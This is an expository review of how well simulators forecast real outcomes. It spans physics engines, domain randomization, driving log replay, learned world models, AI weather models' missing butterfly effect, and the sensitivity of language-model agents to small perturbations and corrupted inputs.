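*Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) argues that success rates are a poor test of a physics engine because they mix the engine's errors with those of the policy and the real setup. It instead compares engines with exact solutions to simple problems, such as a rod pushing a box. This checks whether an engine solves its equations correctly, but those equations may not describe a real box accurately. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial benchmark with detailed models of contact, motors and sensors, has not yet been compared with a physical robot and leaves open which of those details affect how policies rank.

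Another approach is to learn the correction from real data. Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, trained a neural network on simulated grasps by a robot hand and then on a small number of real ones with touch sensors. For a single object, 73.7 per cent of its forecasts ended within 5 cm of the real end point, compared with 52.6 per cent for a network trained only on real data. With several kinds of object, the figures were 64.7 and 47.1 per cent. The test sets may have been small, since the first pair of percentages matches 14 and 10 out of 19, and the second matches 11 and 8 out of 17. The researchers report that errors still build up in long forecasts, especially when contacts change often.

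### Domain randomization

Engineers who cannot make a simulator accurate can train a policy to cope with many inaccurate ones. In *domain randomization*, each training run uses a simulator with different randomly chosen settings, such as friction, mass, delay and sensor noise. If $\xi$ stands for one set of settings and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected score under them, training maximises the average

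$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right].$$

A policy trained across several simulators gains little from exploiting a flaw that only one of them has. This training method should work in reality if the real system behaves enough like some of the simulated ones.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied this to an arm that pushes a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They varied 95 settings, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its default) and the puck's friction coefficient (from 0.1 to 5). They trained the policies only in simulation. The table shows success rates, with every policy tested under randomized settings in simulation.

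| What the policy uses | Randomized training | Simulation | Real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state and a learned memory | Yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Current state and the last 8 steps | Yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only | Yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only | No | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of randomization because the policies use the same information. The difference between them is large, although there were few trials, and zero successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in four. Memory helps because the policy can infer from the puck's response how heavy or slippery it is, and adjust.

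Peng and colleagues also trained the memory policy with one setting held fixed at a time. Success on the real arm fell to 64 per cent without variation in the arm's mass, 48 per cent without variation in friction, 29 per cent without variation in the duration of actions, and 25 per cent without simulated sensor noise. The usual variation in duration lengthened actions by only 1 to 8 milliseconds on average.

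For the policy with memory, the performance gap was only two percentage points, but the reality gap was much larger. When the researchers sent the same commands to the simulated and the real arm, the joints followed visibly different paths. The policy succeeded because it kept correcting the puck's position, and it did about as well after they attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

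This makes domain randomization a poor way to forecast a particular push. The 91 per cent is an average over simulated pucks that range from very slippery to almost immovable, and the real puck is only one case. Each simulator predicts a different position for it after two seconds. Randomization also doesn't cover effects that the simulator lacks. Varying a single friction coefficient would not reproduce the way plywood's friction depends on direction. Jing and colleagues object that wide randomization often gives up accuracy for robustness and still misses the abrupt changes that contact causes. Jankowski and colleagues are more favourable and believe randomization is the main reason why trained policies manipulate objects better than planners that assume an exact model.

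### Recorded drivers do not react

Developers of self-driving cars often test a policy on recorded traffic. In *log replay*, the simulator places the tested car in a recorded scene and moves everyone else exactly as they moved originally. The other vehicles' behaviour is perfectly realistic if the tested car also moves as the original car did.

Problems begin when the tested car does something the recorded car didn't. Suppose the recorded car pulled out in front of a van, and the van braked. If the tested car waits instead, the replayed van still brakes, although the road ahead is clear. If the tested car pulls out and then slows down more than the original did, the van may drive into it, although a real driver would have braked harder. Replay can also hide danger. A tested car that edges into a junction might make a real driver swerve into the next lane, but the replayed driver continues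 as recorded. Once the tested car deviates in a way another driver would have noticed, the replay no longer shows what would have happened, and later parts of the recording become less and less relevant.

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving, and gave the car a different but physically possible path in each, such as another lane, turn or speed. While all other road users repeated their recorded movements, the car collided with one of them within eight seconds in 83 per cent of the scenes. The researchers deliberately chose paths that conflict with other traffic but that reasonable drivers could accommodate, so the figure applies to scenes where other drivers' reactions matter and is a poor guide to ordinary driving.

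Log replay remains common for practical reasons. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its driving model among reactive vehicles but tests it on replay, so that errors in the simulated traffic do not affect the score. This makes the test repeatable, but it can misjudge a car whose behaviour would have made other drivers react. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses replay even in training, because its reward compares the car's path with the recorded human driver's. If the other vehicles reacted, the recorded path might no longer be sensible.

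### Simulated traffic that reacts

In a reactive simulation, the tested policy chooses the car's next movement, and a traffic model chooses the other vehicles' movements from the map and the recent positions of all vehicles. The simulator then updates the scene and repeats. Older traffic models use fixed rules, such as slowing down when the gap to the car in front shrinks. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces such rules with a neural network trained on recorded driving, and updates every vehicle ten times per second.

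This removes the most obvious failures of replay but adds a new source of model error. Zhang and colleagues point out that as the tested car moves further from its recorded path, the traffic model's inputs become less like its training data.

Standard tests can miss this problem. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used comparison of traffic models, the model controls all the vehicles, including the self-driving car, and scores well if the traffic resembles the recording. It can therefore coordinate the vehicles to avoid collisions. In real use, a different policy drives the car and may do something the traffic model did not predict. *ReactSim-Bench* fixes the car's altered path in advance and tests only how the other vehicles react. It counts collisions where the simulated drivers are at fault, departures from the road, driving against traffic, and movements that no real vehicle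 could make.

These measures test whether a reaction is reasonable. They cannot test whether the driver would have reacted that way, because the driver in the recording never faced the altered path. A traffic model in which everyone always brakes in time would do well on the collision count, but it would make a reckless policy look safer than it is.

The same limitation applies when people use simulation to judge what would have happened on a real road. *ReactDrive* (2026) describes a system that generates video of how a recorded scene might have continued if the car had acted differently, for example by turning right. When the car follows its actual path, the researchers can compare the generated traffic with the recording, and *ReactDrive* matched it more closely than the other systems tested. For altered paths they had to use indirect measures, including how closely the car followed the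 requested path, how often vehicles collided, and which videos viewers preferred. *ReactDrive* did best on these too, but a low collision rate and a convincing video do not show that the real drivers would have reacted that way.

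## Learned simulators: forecast accuracy and sensitivity to small changes

A *learned simulator*, also called a world model, is a neural network that has learned from examples to predict the next state or camera image, without programmed equations for friction, wind or traffic. It can learn effects that engineers find hard to write down, such as how a towel folds, but it may miss anything absent from its training data. It can also forecast the usual course of events accurately and still respond wrongly to a small change. The best measurements of this problem come from weather forecasting, where researchers have decades of records and can compare the networks with physics-based models.

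### How one-step errors compound

A learned simulator normally predicts one short step. For a longer forecast, the computer feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Let $f$ be the real rule that turns the state $x_n$ into $x_{n+1}$, let $g$ be the network, and let $e_n$ be the difference between the forecast $\hat{x}_n$ and the real state. Then

$$e_{n+1} = g(\hat{x}_n) - f(x_n) = \underbrace{g(\hat{x}_n) - g(x_n)}_{\approx\, b\,e_n} + \underbrace{g(x_n) - f(x_n)}_{\eta}.$$

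Here $\eta$ is the error that the network makes in one step from a real state, and $b$ is the factor by which it magnifies a small difference in its input. The recurrence is the same as for a simulator with wrong equations, except that the growth factor is the network's $b$, which may differ from the real system's $a$.

Training on single steps reduces $\eta$ directly but affects $b$ only indirectly, so two networks with the same one-step score can have very different errors in a long rollout. Suppose each network adds 1 mm of error per step to the predicted position of a sliding box. The total error never exceeds 10 mm if $b$ is 0.9, but if $b$ is 1.1 it reaches 57 mm after 20 steps and more than a metre after 50.

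The network's behaviour can also get worse during the rollout. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in simulators that generate video. During training, the network always predicts from real images. In a rollout it predicts from its own output, which may show a slightly blurred bowl, and it has never learned what should follow a blurred bowl. Its next image is therefore worse, and that image becomes the input to the next step. Researchers call this mismatch between training and rollout inputs *exposure bias*. More training of the same kind doesn't remove it, because that training never includes flawed inputs.

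A network can also be too insensitive, with $b$ smaller than $a$, and training barely penalises this when the differences between states are tiny. Two real states a distance $d$ apart are $ad$ apart one step later, but the network's predictions are only $bd$ apart, so its two errors must add up to at least $(a-b)d$. With $a = 5$, $b = 1.1$ and $d = 0.001$ mm, this minimum is about 0.004 mm. Training does little to correct errors this small while the network still makes errors of a millimetre.

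### AI weather models and the missing butterfly effect

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines decades of observations with a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather, one of the best known, was published in 2023 and consists of four separate networks, each with its own time step of 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours.

In a physics-based model, very small errors grow faster than large ones, which is called the multi-scale butterfly effect. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) tests for this effect in Pangu-Weather by running the model several times from almost identical starting conditions. Differences between the runs grew only slowly, with no sign of the effect. LMU Munich, where Selz and Craig did the work, concludes that the model would significantly overestimate how predictable the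 atmosphere is.

Selz and Craig's later study, *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026), tested several leading models and found that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In one group, small differences grew no faster than large ones, and predictability had no limit. Another group showed faster growth and a limit, but only because of numerical noise. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, much of this noise came from graphics processors, and the rapid growth shrank or vanished on ordinary processors. A researcher who tests a network for sensitivity can therefore mistake rounding errors for a butterfly effect.

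To avoid this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran their own networks at higher precision. They started 16 forecasts from each selected date in 2020 and 2021 and measured how far the predicted winds spread apart. The differences in starting conditions ranged from a reference size down to a thousandth of it. The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, whereas differences of every size grew at about the same exponential rate in the AI models.

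The AI models are still chaotic, since small differences grow exponentially. But they behave like Lorenz's 1963 system, so a forecaster who used an AI model to plan new weather stations would expect forecasts to keep improving steadily as measurements became more precise.

### How coarser training data can improve a forecast

The proposed cause is *coarse-graining*, which means removing small or fast motions, or whole variables, from the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid spacing of about 31 km, so it contains no individual eddies or small clouds. A network with a 24-hour step is also trained without any data from between the steps.

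Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this idea on a two-scale version of the Lorenz 96 system, a toy atmosphere with known equations. It has eight large, slow variables, each coupled to 32 small, fast ones. They trained some networks on all 264 variables and others on only the eight large ones, using different time steps. They then measured how fast a tiny difference grew in the large variables over about one day of simulated time. The table shows these growth rates as Lyapunov exponents, with one time unit equal to about five days.

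| System | Exponent per time unit | Time for a difference to double |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network, all variables, shortest step | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network, large variables only, shortest step | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network, large variables only, step ten times longer | 2.81 | 30 hours |

The exponents varied considerably between starting states, but they differed much more between the two kinds of network. The network with the least complete data had an exponent about an eighth of the correct value, yet it forecast the large variables about seven times more accurately than the network with complete data.

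A simplified example shows how a network can forecast more accurately than a simulator that computes every eddy, yet miss the effect of small changes. Suppose small eddies push tomorrow's wind speed up or down by an unpredictable amount, typically 1 metre per second. A network with no data on the eddies can learn their average effect, which is zero, and its error will typically be 1 metre per second. A simulator that computes every eddy, but whose eddies no longer match the real ones, adds a push unrelated to the real push, so its error is typically 1.4 metres per second. But if only the eddies changed, the network's forecast would stay the same even though the real wind would change.

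The faster error growth may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. With the shortest step, the error of the network trained on all variables was already about seven times as large after a single step (0.038 against 0.0056). That network had to learn 264 variables with hidden layers of the same size, so its error may be larger partly because its task is harder. The difference in difficulty doesn't affect the exponents, because each one comes from comparing two runs of the same network.

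Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Forecasters usually call a forecast skilful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather correlate above 0.6 with the real ones. The network with the 24-hour step stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and the one with the 1-hour step for 2.0 days. As the step became shorter, small starting differences began to grow faster than large ones. In the 1-hour network, these small differences grew first at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones, as the theory of the butterfly effect predicts.

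This evidence is weaker than the Lorenz 96 results because shortening the step also makes errors enter the forecast more often. The 1-hour network takes 48 steps to cover two days, while the 24-hour network takes only nine steps to cover nine days. The ordinary compounding of these errors could therefore account for much of the lost skill. Some of the rapid growth also looks unphysical. The 1-hour network becomes unstable near the poles and generates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Its fastest early growth doesn't always coincide with rain, whereas in physics-based models it does. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth butterfly-like and don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

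Another sign of coarse-graining comes from networks trained to predict yesterday's weather from today's. This should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing erase differences over time, so many different pasts lead to almost the same present. A simulator that runs the equations in reverse also magnifies every small error. In Lorenz's 1963 system, errors grow about 16 times faster backwards than forwards. Yet a network trained on ERA5 predicted the past skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. In the Lorenz 96 tests, the networks with complete data failed to predict the past, as the equations do when run in reverse. The coarser data had apparently left out most of the processes that make the past hard to recover.

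Other explanations for the slow growth fit less well. Some researchers suspected the training objective, because a network that minimises its average error tends to produce smooth, blurred forecasts. But the Lorenz 96 networks all had the same objective, and only those with complete or nearly complete data showed rapid growth. Generative models also lack rapid growth, even though their forecasts are sharp. Others suspected the way ERA5 blends observations with a model, but networks trained on PlaSim, a simplified climate model that uses no observations, show the same slow growth.

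### Whether the network or the physics model is right

Most of what scientists know about the butterfly effect in the atmosphere comes from physics-based simulations, which have faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore caution that an AI model that disagrees with such a simulation isn't necessarily wrong. The model may have learned a different but valid way to forecast the weather.

This caution applies to the real atmosphere, but not to PlaSim or Lorenz 96. In those two systems, the network has to predict what the equations that generated its training data would produce, and small differences grow quickly under those equations. The networks therefore underestimate sensitivity in those systems. They probably also underestimate the real atmosphere's sensitivity, unless the physics-based models greatly exaggerate it.

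This error may matter little for everyday forecasts. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* notes that measurement errors are still so large that the butterfly effect is negligible by comparison. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI and physics-based models behaved similarly when the starting differences were larger.

Newer AI weather models produce many forecasts from one starting state by adding random numbers to their calculations. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with the European centre's physics-based system. Each model produced 50 five-day forecasts from a single date in June 2021, when strong storms were over North America. In all four AI models, the differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and above, these differences grew about as fast as in the physics-based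 system.

The study concludes that the AI models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences, but its results at 400 km show this for only one of the four, NeuralGCM. In the other three, as in the physics-based system, differences between forecasts at that scale started out about as large as they could get, so there was no early growth to observe. NeuralGCM's initial differences were more than ten times smaller, and they shrank over the first few hours before levelling off. Its coarse grid may be part of the reason, since features 400 km across are close to the smallest it can represent. We could learn more about the other three from a test with much smaller random differences.

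Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim have used AI models to study how far ahead the weather can be predicted, most recently in *Atmospheric predictability beyond 30 days with machine learning* (2026). A computer can calculate how each small change to a network's starting state would alter its forecast days later. Someone who already knows how the weather turned out can use this to adjust the starting state until the forecast fits better. If the adjusted forecast stays close to the real weather for a month, the network has a path that follows the weather for that long, much as a shadowing path stays close to a computed run. This doesn't show that anyone could have found the right starting state in advance. If the network lacks the fast error growth of the real atmosphere, the long match may also be due more to that difference than to the predictability of the weather.

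### Forecasting the effect of a small intervention

These results suggest that a simulator can predict the usual course of events well and still understate how far a small intervention would change it, although none of the weather studies tested this. Measurement errors are large enough that an ordinary forecast loses little accuracy when the network mishandles tiny differences. But an intervention may be a difference much smaller than the measurement errors, and comparing a forecast with the action to one without it depends on how the network handles that difference.

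According to the Lorenz 96 exponents, a difference that is still small grows about 80-fold in a day under the true equations, but less than twofold in the network trained on large variables with the longer step. Suppose someone uses a network of this kind to test whether removing some humidity near a cyclone would weaken it. The forecasts with and without the removal would stay close, and the small gap would look like a clean estimate of the removal's effect. In reality, the two storms might soon differ in many unrelated ways, so the forecaster would be too confident about the outcome of this particular storm.

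A coarse network could still predict the average effect over many storms correctly, because it can learn how small motions affect large ones on average. AI climate models trained on coarse data reproduce many long-run statistics closely. However, in work cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, Fabrizio Falasca found in 2025 that simple learned models with missing variables failed to reproduce how a system responds to an external disturbance. Matching the statistics of the undisturbed system therefore doesn't show that a network can predict the effect of an action.

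The same problem could arise outside weather forecasting wherever the training data leave out the details through which small differences grow. For example, a traffic model trained only on car positions has no information about which drivers are looking at their phones.

### Video simulators that drift

Many learned simulators for robots take a few recent camera images and the robot's planned movements, and generate a short video of what the cameras would show next. Bardhan and colleagues studied one called Ctrl-World, which uses six recent frames to generate the next five for three cameras at once. They ran it 14 times in succession, covering about 11 seconds, and compared the result with recordings of a real arm making the same movements. Within seconds, the simulated arm drifted from its commanded path, and a bowl turned into a shapeless blob.

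They reduced the drift by training the network on its own flawed output. The network first generates up to nine clips in a row, so that its errors build up, and then generates 16 alternative continuations. A program scores each continuation by how closely it resembles the real recording, and training makes the better ones more likely. The table compares the networks' scores before and after this training, averaged over the 11 seconds. LPIPS measures how different two images look (0 if they are identical), and SSIM measures how similar they are (1 if identical).

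| Camera | LPIPS before | LPIPS after | SSIM before | SSIM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside views | 0.081 | 0.070 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Robot's wrist | 0.310 | 0.277 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The improvement was modest, but the new network did better on about 98 per cent of the recordings, and people who compared the videos preferred its version 174 times out of 217. Both networks' predictions still got worse as the rollout went on, and they remained much less accurate for the wrist view, which shows contact with objects most closely, than for the outside views.

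The scoring method may matter less than exposing the network to flawed inputs. When Bardhan and colleagues instead trained the network to produce the correct next images from its own flawed history, the results were almost as good over a slightly shorter rollout (an SSIM of 0.868 for the outside views, compared with 0.872).

Some of the error also comes from the data. The simulator in *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) receives the planned movement as a drawing of the robot in each camera view. If the recorded camera positions are wrong, the drawing doesn't line up with the video. The researchers corrected the camera positions in two large collections of robot recordings, and the average error in the position of the simulated hand fell from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels in one collection and from 11.8 to 8.1 in the other.

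### Invented successes

A stable, sharp video can still show the wrong outcome. Suppose a gripper closes a centimetre to the side of a cup and lifts. The real cup stays on the table, but in some video simulators it rises with the gripper. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) call this "hallucinated success" and found it to be the most common failure in simulators trained on human demonstrations.

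They attribute it to the training data. People record demonstrations to teach robots a task, so most recordings show the task going well. A network trained on them rarely sees a gripper close and lift without the object following, so it predicts that the object will follow even when the gripper is slightly out of place. As with the weather models, a small change in the input has too little effect on the forecast. Here, though, the real system is sensitive because there is a threshold between a grasp and a miss, which does not require chaos.

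Yin and colleagues collected more varied data by letting a robot play. One AI model proposed tasks based on the scene, such as pushing or stacking an object, and another attempted them, for up to eight hours without supervision. The attempts produced many missed grasps, slips and collisions. They then tested simulators trained on different data against more than 500 clips of real robots. The table shows the LPIPS error for each kind of event.

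| Event in the real clip | Demonstrations, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object deforms | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data in each case, play barely changed the error on successes but reduced it by 18 per cent on missed grasps. This difference supports the explanation that the demonstrations contained too few failures. Six hours of play by a human operator helped less, leaving an error of 0.071 on missed grasps.

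The table also shows that image comparison is a weak test. The simulator trained on demonstrations had a slightly lower error on missed grasps than on successes, even though its most common fault was showing successes that did not happen. The cup takes up only a small part of the image, so a video with the cup in the wrong place can still closely resemble the real one.

A simulator's false successes do more damage when a policy trains inside it, because the policy can learn to miss in ways that the simulator shows as successes. Yin and colleagues found that this made training unstable in a simulator learned from demonstrations, and real success rates could fall. Training in a simulator learned from play improved real success rates by up to 65 per cent.

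Li and colleagues tried to remove invented successes without collecting new robot data. They took recorded movements, shifted the hand's final position, and had DreamTrue generate a video of each altered movement. No real video of these movements exists, but some errors are still obvious, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. The researchers trained a second network on human judgements of thousands of generated videos to spot such errors, then trained DreamTrue to avoid them.

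They tested the result on 160 altered movements, with three people checking each video. They also tested four other simulators: EnerVerse-AC, Genie Envisioner, DreamDojo and GE-Sim 2.0. The middle column of the table shows, in decibels, how closely each simulator reproduced real videos of unaltered movements. Each increase of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller.

| Simulator | Image accuracy, recorded movements | Videos with interaction errors, altered movements |
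|---|---|---|
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.17 | 48.12% |
| Genie Envisioner | 20.72 | 54.38% |
| DreamDojo | 19.27 | 16.25% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.91 | 7.50% |
| DreamTrue, before the extra training | 22.66 | 48.12% |
| DreamTrue, after the extra training | 23.06 | 6.25% |

Before the extra training, DreamTrue reproduced recorded movements more accurately than any of the four other simulators, but it made interaction errors in almost half of the altered movements. Its accuracy on robots' usual movements therefore did not show how well it would handle a changed action. After the extra training, it made errors in 10 videos, compared with 12 for GE-Sim 2.0, which is only a small difference.

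The people checking the videos could judge only whether an outcome was plausible. If the simulator shows a near miss where the real gripper would barely have caught the object, they would see no error in the video. Training against implausible successes could make a simulator too pessimistic, and this test would not detect it.

Li and colleagues had DreamTrue predict the outcomes of 240 attempts by four robot policies in a physics-based simulator. Its predicted success rate for each combination of policy, task and difficulty was off by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline simulator. The baseline was too optimistic mainly about the weakest policies, and a line fitted to its predictions gives a success rate of about 9 per cent for a policy that never succeeds. DreamTrue's predictions were almost unbiased overall. However, each combination had only ten attempts,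 and a wrongly predicted success can cancel out a wrongly predicted failure within the same ten. The actual outcomes also came from a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how often DreamTrue would be right about a real robot.

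## Small perturbations in language-model agents and simulated societies

A language-model agent acts by writing text. The model receives a task, then writes its reasoning and a command for a tool, such as a file search. A program runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model then receives the whole text as input and writes the next command.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If two runs of the same task differ in one token, the model computes slightly different probabilities for everything that follows. Often only the phrasing changes. But if the different token leads to a different command, the tool returns a different result, and the two runs continue from different information.

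### Where the differences come from

Developers introduce some of the variation deliberately. The model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the program picks token $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the *temperature* setting. If the top two tokens have scores that differ by 1 and the others score far lower, the program picks the second-best token about 27 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 0.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0.2. At temperature zero, it always picks the top token.

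A run at temperature zero should repeat exactly, but it often doesn't. Rounding errors vary with the order of additions, as in physics simulators, and on a shared server that order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests are processed together. The errors are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the top two scores are almost equal.

Differences in wording are another source of small perturbations. A user can phrase the same request in different ways, and the chosen phrasing stays in the agent's context for the whole run.

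For a language-model agent, tool outputs correspond to sensor readings, and errors in them correspond to sensor noise. These errors can be systematic. An outdated policy document, for example, is wrong in the same way every time the agent opens it, so rereading it doesn't average out the error.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much runs of the same task vary. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each fix. They combined three open models with two *scaffolds*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and tried each combination at its recommended temperature and at zero. They ran each of these twelve set-ups ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

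Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. This is no more variation than chance would produce. If each problem had an independent 30 per cent chance of being solved, the standard deviation would be about 2 points. The observed values are lower, probably because agents almost always solve some problems and almost never solve others.

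Results on single problems were much less predictable. One model, DeepSWE-preview, succeeded in 34.4 per cent of attempts with one of the scaffolds. Given five attempts at each problem, it would solve 52.9 per cent of the problems at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. It would therefore solve about 37 per cent of the problems in some attempts but not in others.

Bjarnason and colleagues also recorded the first token at which two runs of the same problem differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the median was token 9 at temperature 1 and token 32 at temperature zero. Temperature zero delays the split but doesn't prevent it. If every token had the same chance of causing a split, a median of 56 would mean a chance of about 1.2 per cent per token, and almost no pair of runs would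 still match after 1,000 tokens.

The delay did not make success rates more consistent. With the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation of DeepSWE-preview's success rate across evaluations was 1.0 percentage points at both temperatures, but the average fell by about a third at temperature zero, from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent.

The position of the first different token shows where the wording of two runs diverges, but differently worded runs can still produce equally good fixes. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero also differed in outcome. Both had to change a component of Django, a web framework, and their first 93 tokens were identical. One run then continued with a plan to search for the component by name, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second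 searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes of two runs to token 94, but a single pair of runs can't establish this. Each version of the token might lead to success half the time, with the result depending on something later. A better test would restart the agent many times from each version and compare the success rates. They also infer from the early splits that outcomes will vary more on longer tasks. That may be true, but a longer run also gives an agent more chances to test its work and fix mistakes, which could make the outcomes more alike.

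### Whether language models are chaotic

Several papers from 2026 describe language models as chaotic, but they measure different things. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, came closest to the usual measurement of a Lyapunov exponent. They ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero and shifted the prompt's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, by a tiny random amount. They then compared the model's internal state with that of an unaltered run, token by token, and fitted an exponential curve to the distance between the two.

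The curve fitted poorly. In about 90 per cent of pairs, both runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their internal states could even shrink, giving a negative exponent. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped to near its maximum. Jaca and colleagues regard this as a sign of chaos, but acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. They propose using the number of tokens before the first difference instead.

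They also limited how many earlier tokens the model could use. When it could use only the current token, the runs never separated. With a window of intermediate length, the runs often stayed together permanently, because the altered prompt moved out of the window before it had changed any token. Choosing a token thus discards any difference too small to change the choice, much as a digital telephone line removes slight noise by rounding each signal to a 0 or a 1. With a long window, the altered prompt stays available, so its effect can still appear hundreds of tokens later.

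Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined a single pass through the model's layers, without following the text as it grew. They shifted the embeddings of an input $x$ by $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$ and calculated

$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\lVert f(x+\epsilon v) - f(x)\rVert}{\epsilon},$$

where $f$ is the internal state from which the model computes its token scores. This is a magnification factor, and it has no growth rate over time. The smallest shifts had no effect at all, somewhat larger ones caused sudden jumps due to rounding, and above that the output followed the input in the normal way.

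The magnification factors can exceed a million even when the output barely changes. A shift of $10^{-10}$ that changes the output by 0.0001 gives a factor of a million, but a change of 0.0001 would rarely alter a token. Averaging about 100 passes with slight added noise lowered one estimate from above 900 to about 600, close to the 615 expected without rounding errors, so much of the apparent sensitivity was rounding noise.

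When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that noise can decide which one the model outputs. Islam and colleagues constructed an input that gave the top two tokens almost equal scores, then mapped which one scored higher as they shifted the embeddings by up to $10^{-8}$. The top token differed in about 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points, in a pattern like television static. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary text comes this close to a tie. The researchers also suggested that such errors explain many failures of systems in which several agents work together, but they didn't test this.

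A Lyapunov exponent is well defined if the model never has to choose a token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a loop that feeds a continuous mixture of possible tokens back into a small model. In one case the internal state was chaotic, with an exponent of 0.091 per step, so small differences doubled about every eight steps. The most probable tokens still repeated the same cycle of seven throughout, so the system would have looked predictable to anyone who saw only those tokens.

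*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines a finite-time exponent for ordinary text generation and notes that nobody has measured it for language models. The exponent may be of little use for text. Its strict definition requires the starting difference to shrink towards zero, but two different texts must differ by at least one token, and a small enough change to the embeddings leaves every token of a given run the same unless two scores are exactly tied. A model with a fixed context length also has finitely many possible inputs, so if it always picks the top token, it must eventually repeat itself.

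That last objection is weak by itself, because it applies to any computer simulation, including one of Lorenz's 1963 system. But in that simulation, a tiny difference grows exponentially for a long time before it becomes large, so we can measure its growth rate. In a language model's text, the first visible difference is already a whole token, which may begin a different plan.

The evidence therefore supports sensitivity to small changes, but not exponential growth at a measurable rate. A near-tie between tokens is a threshold, like the edge of the shelf, but a long text contains many near-ties, and a developer can't keep the agent away from all of them. In practice, forecasting one particular run is therefore much like forecasting a chaotic system.

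### Wrong information in an agent's inputs

Larger errors in what an agent is told can lower the average success rate as well as change individual runs. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which contains work from banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which contains tasks that use ordinary software. The researchers altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work, or the descriptions of the tools. They removed something necessary, added something irrelevant, or made something false, which gave 12 kinds of corruption. Each corrupted task remained solvable, although an agent with missing information sometimes had to ask for it.

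Every model did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8 per cent, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4 per cent. On APEX-Agents, the loss ranged from 2.5 per cent for Kimi-K3 to 46.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Missing information in the user's request was the most damaging single corruption on Toolathlon, whereas several kinds of corruption did similar damage on APEX-Agents.

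The researchers ran each version of a task only once per model. A score of 28 per cent on 25 Toolathlon tasks means seven successes, and another run could easily have produced five or nine. The differences between models are therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a loss in all 20 comparisons.

For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the smallest changes to the tools did the most harm. A false description of a working tool lowered success by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. The groups were small and contained different tasks, but Xu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A call to a missing tool returns an error that the agent can respond to, whereas a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent sees no sign of a mistake to correct.

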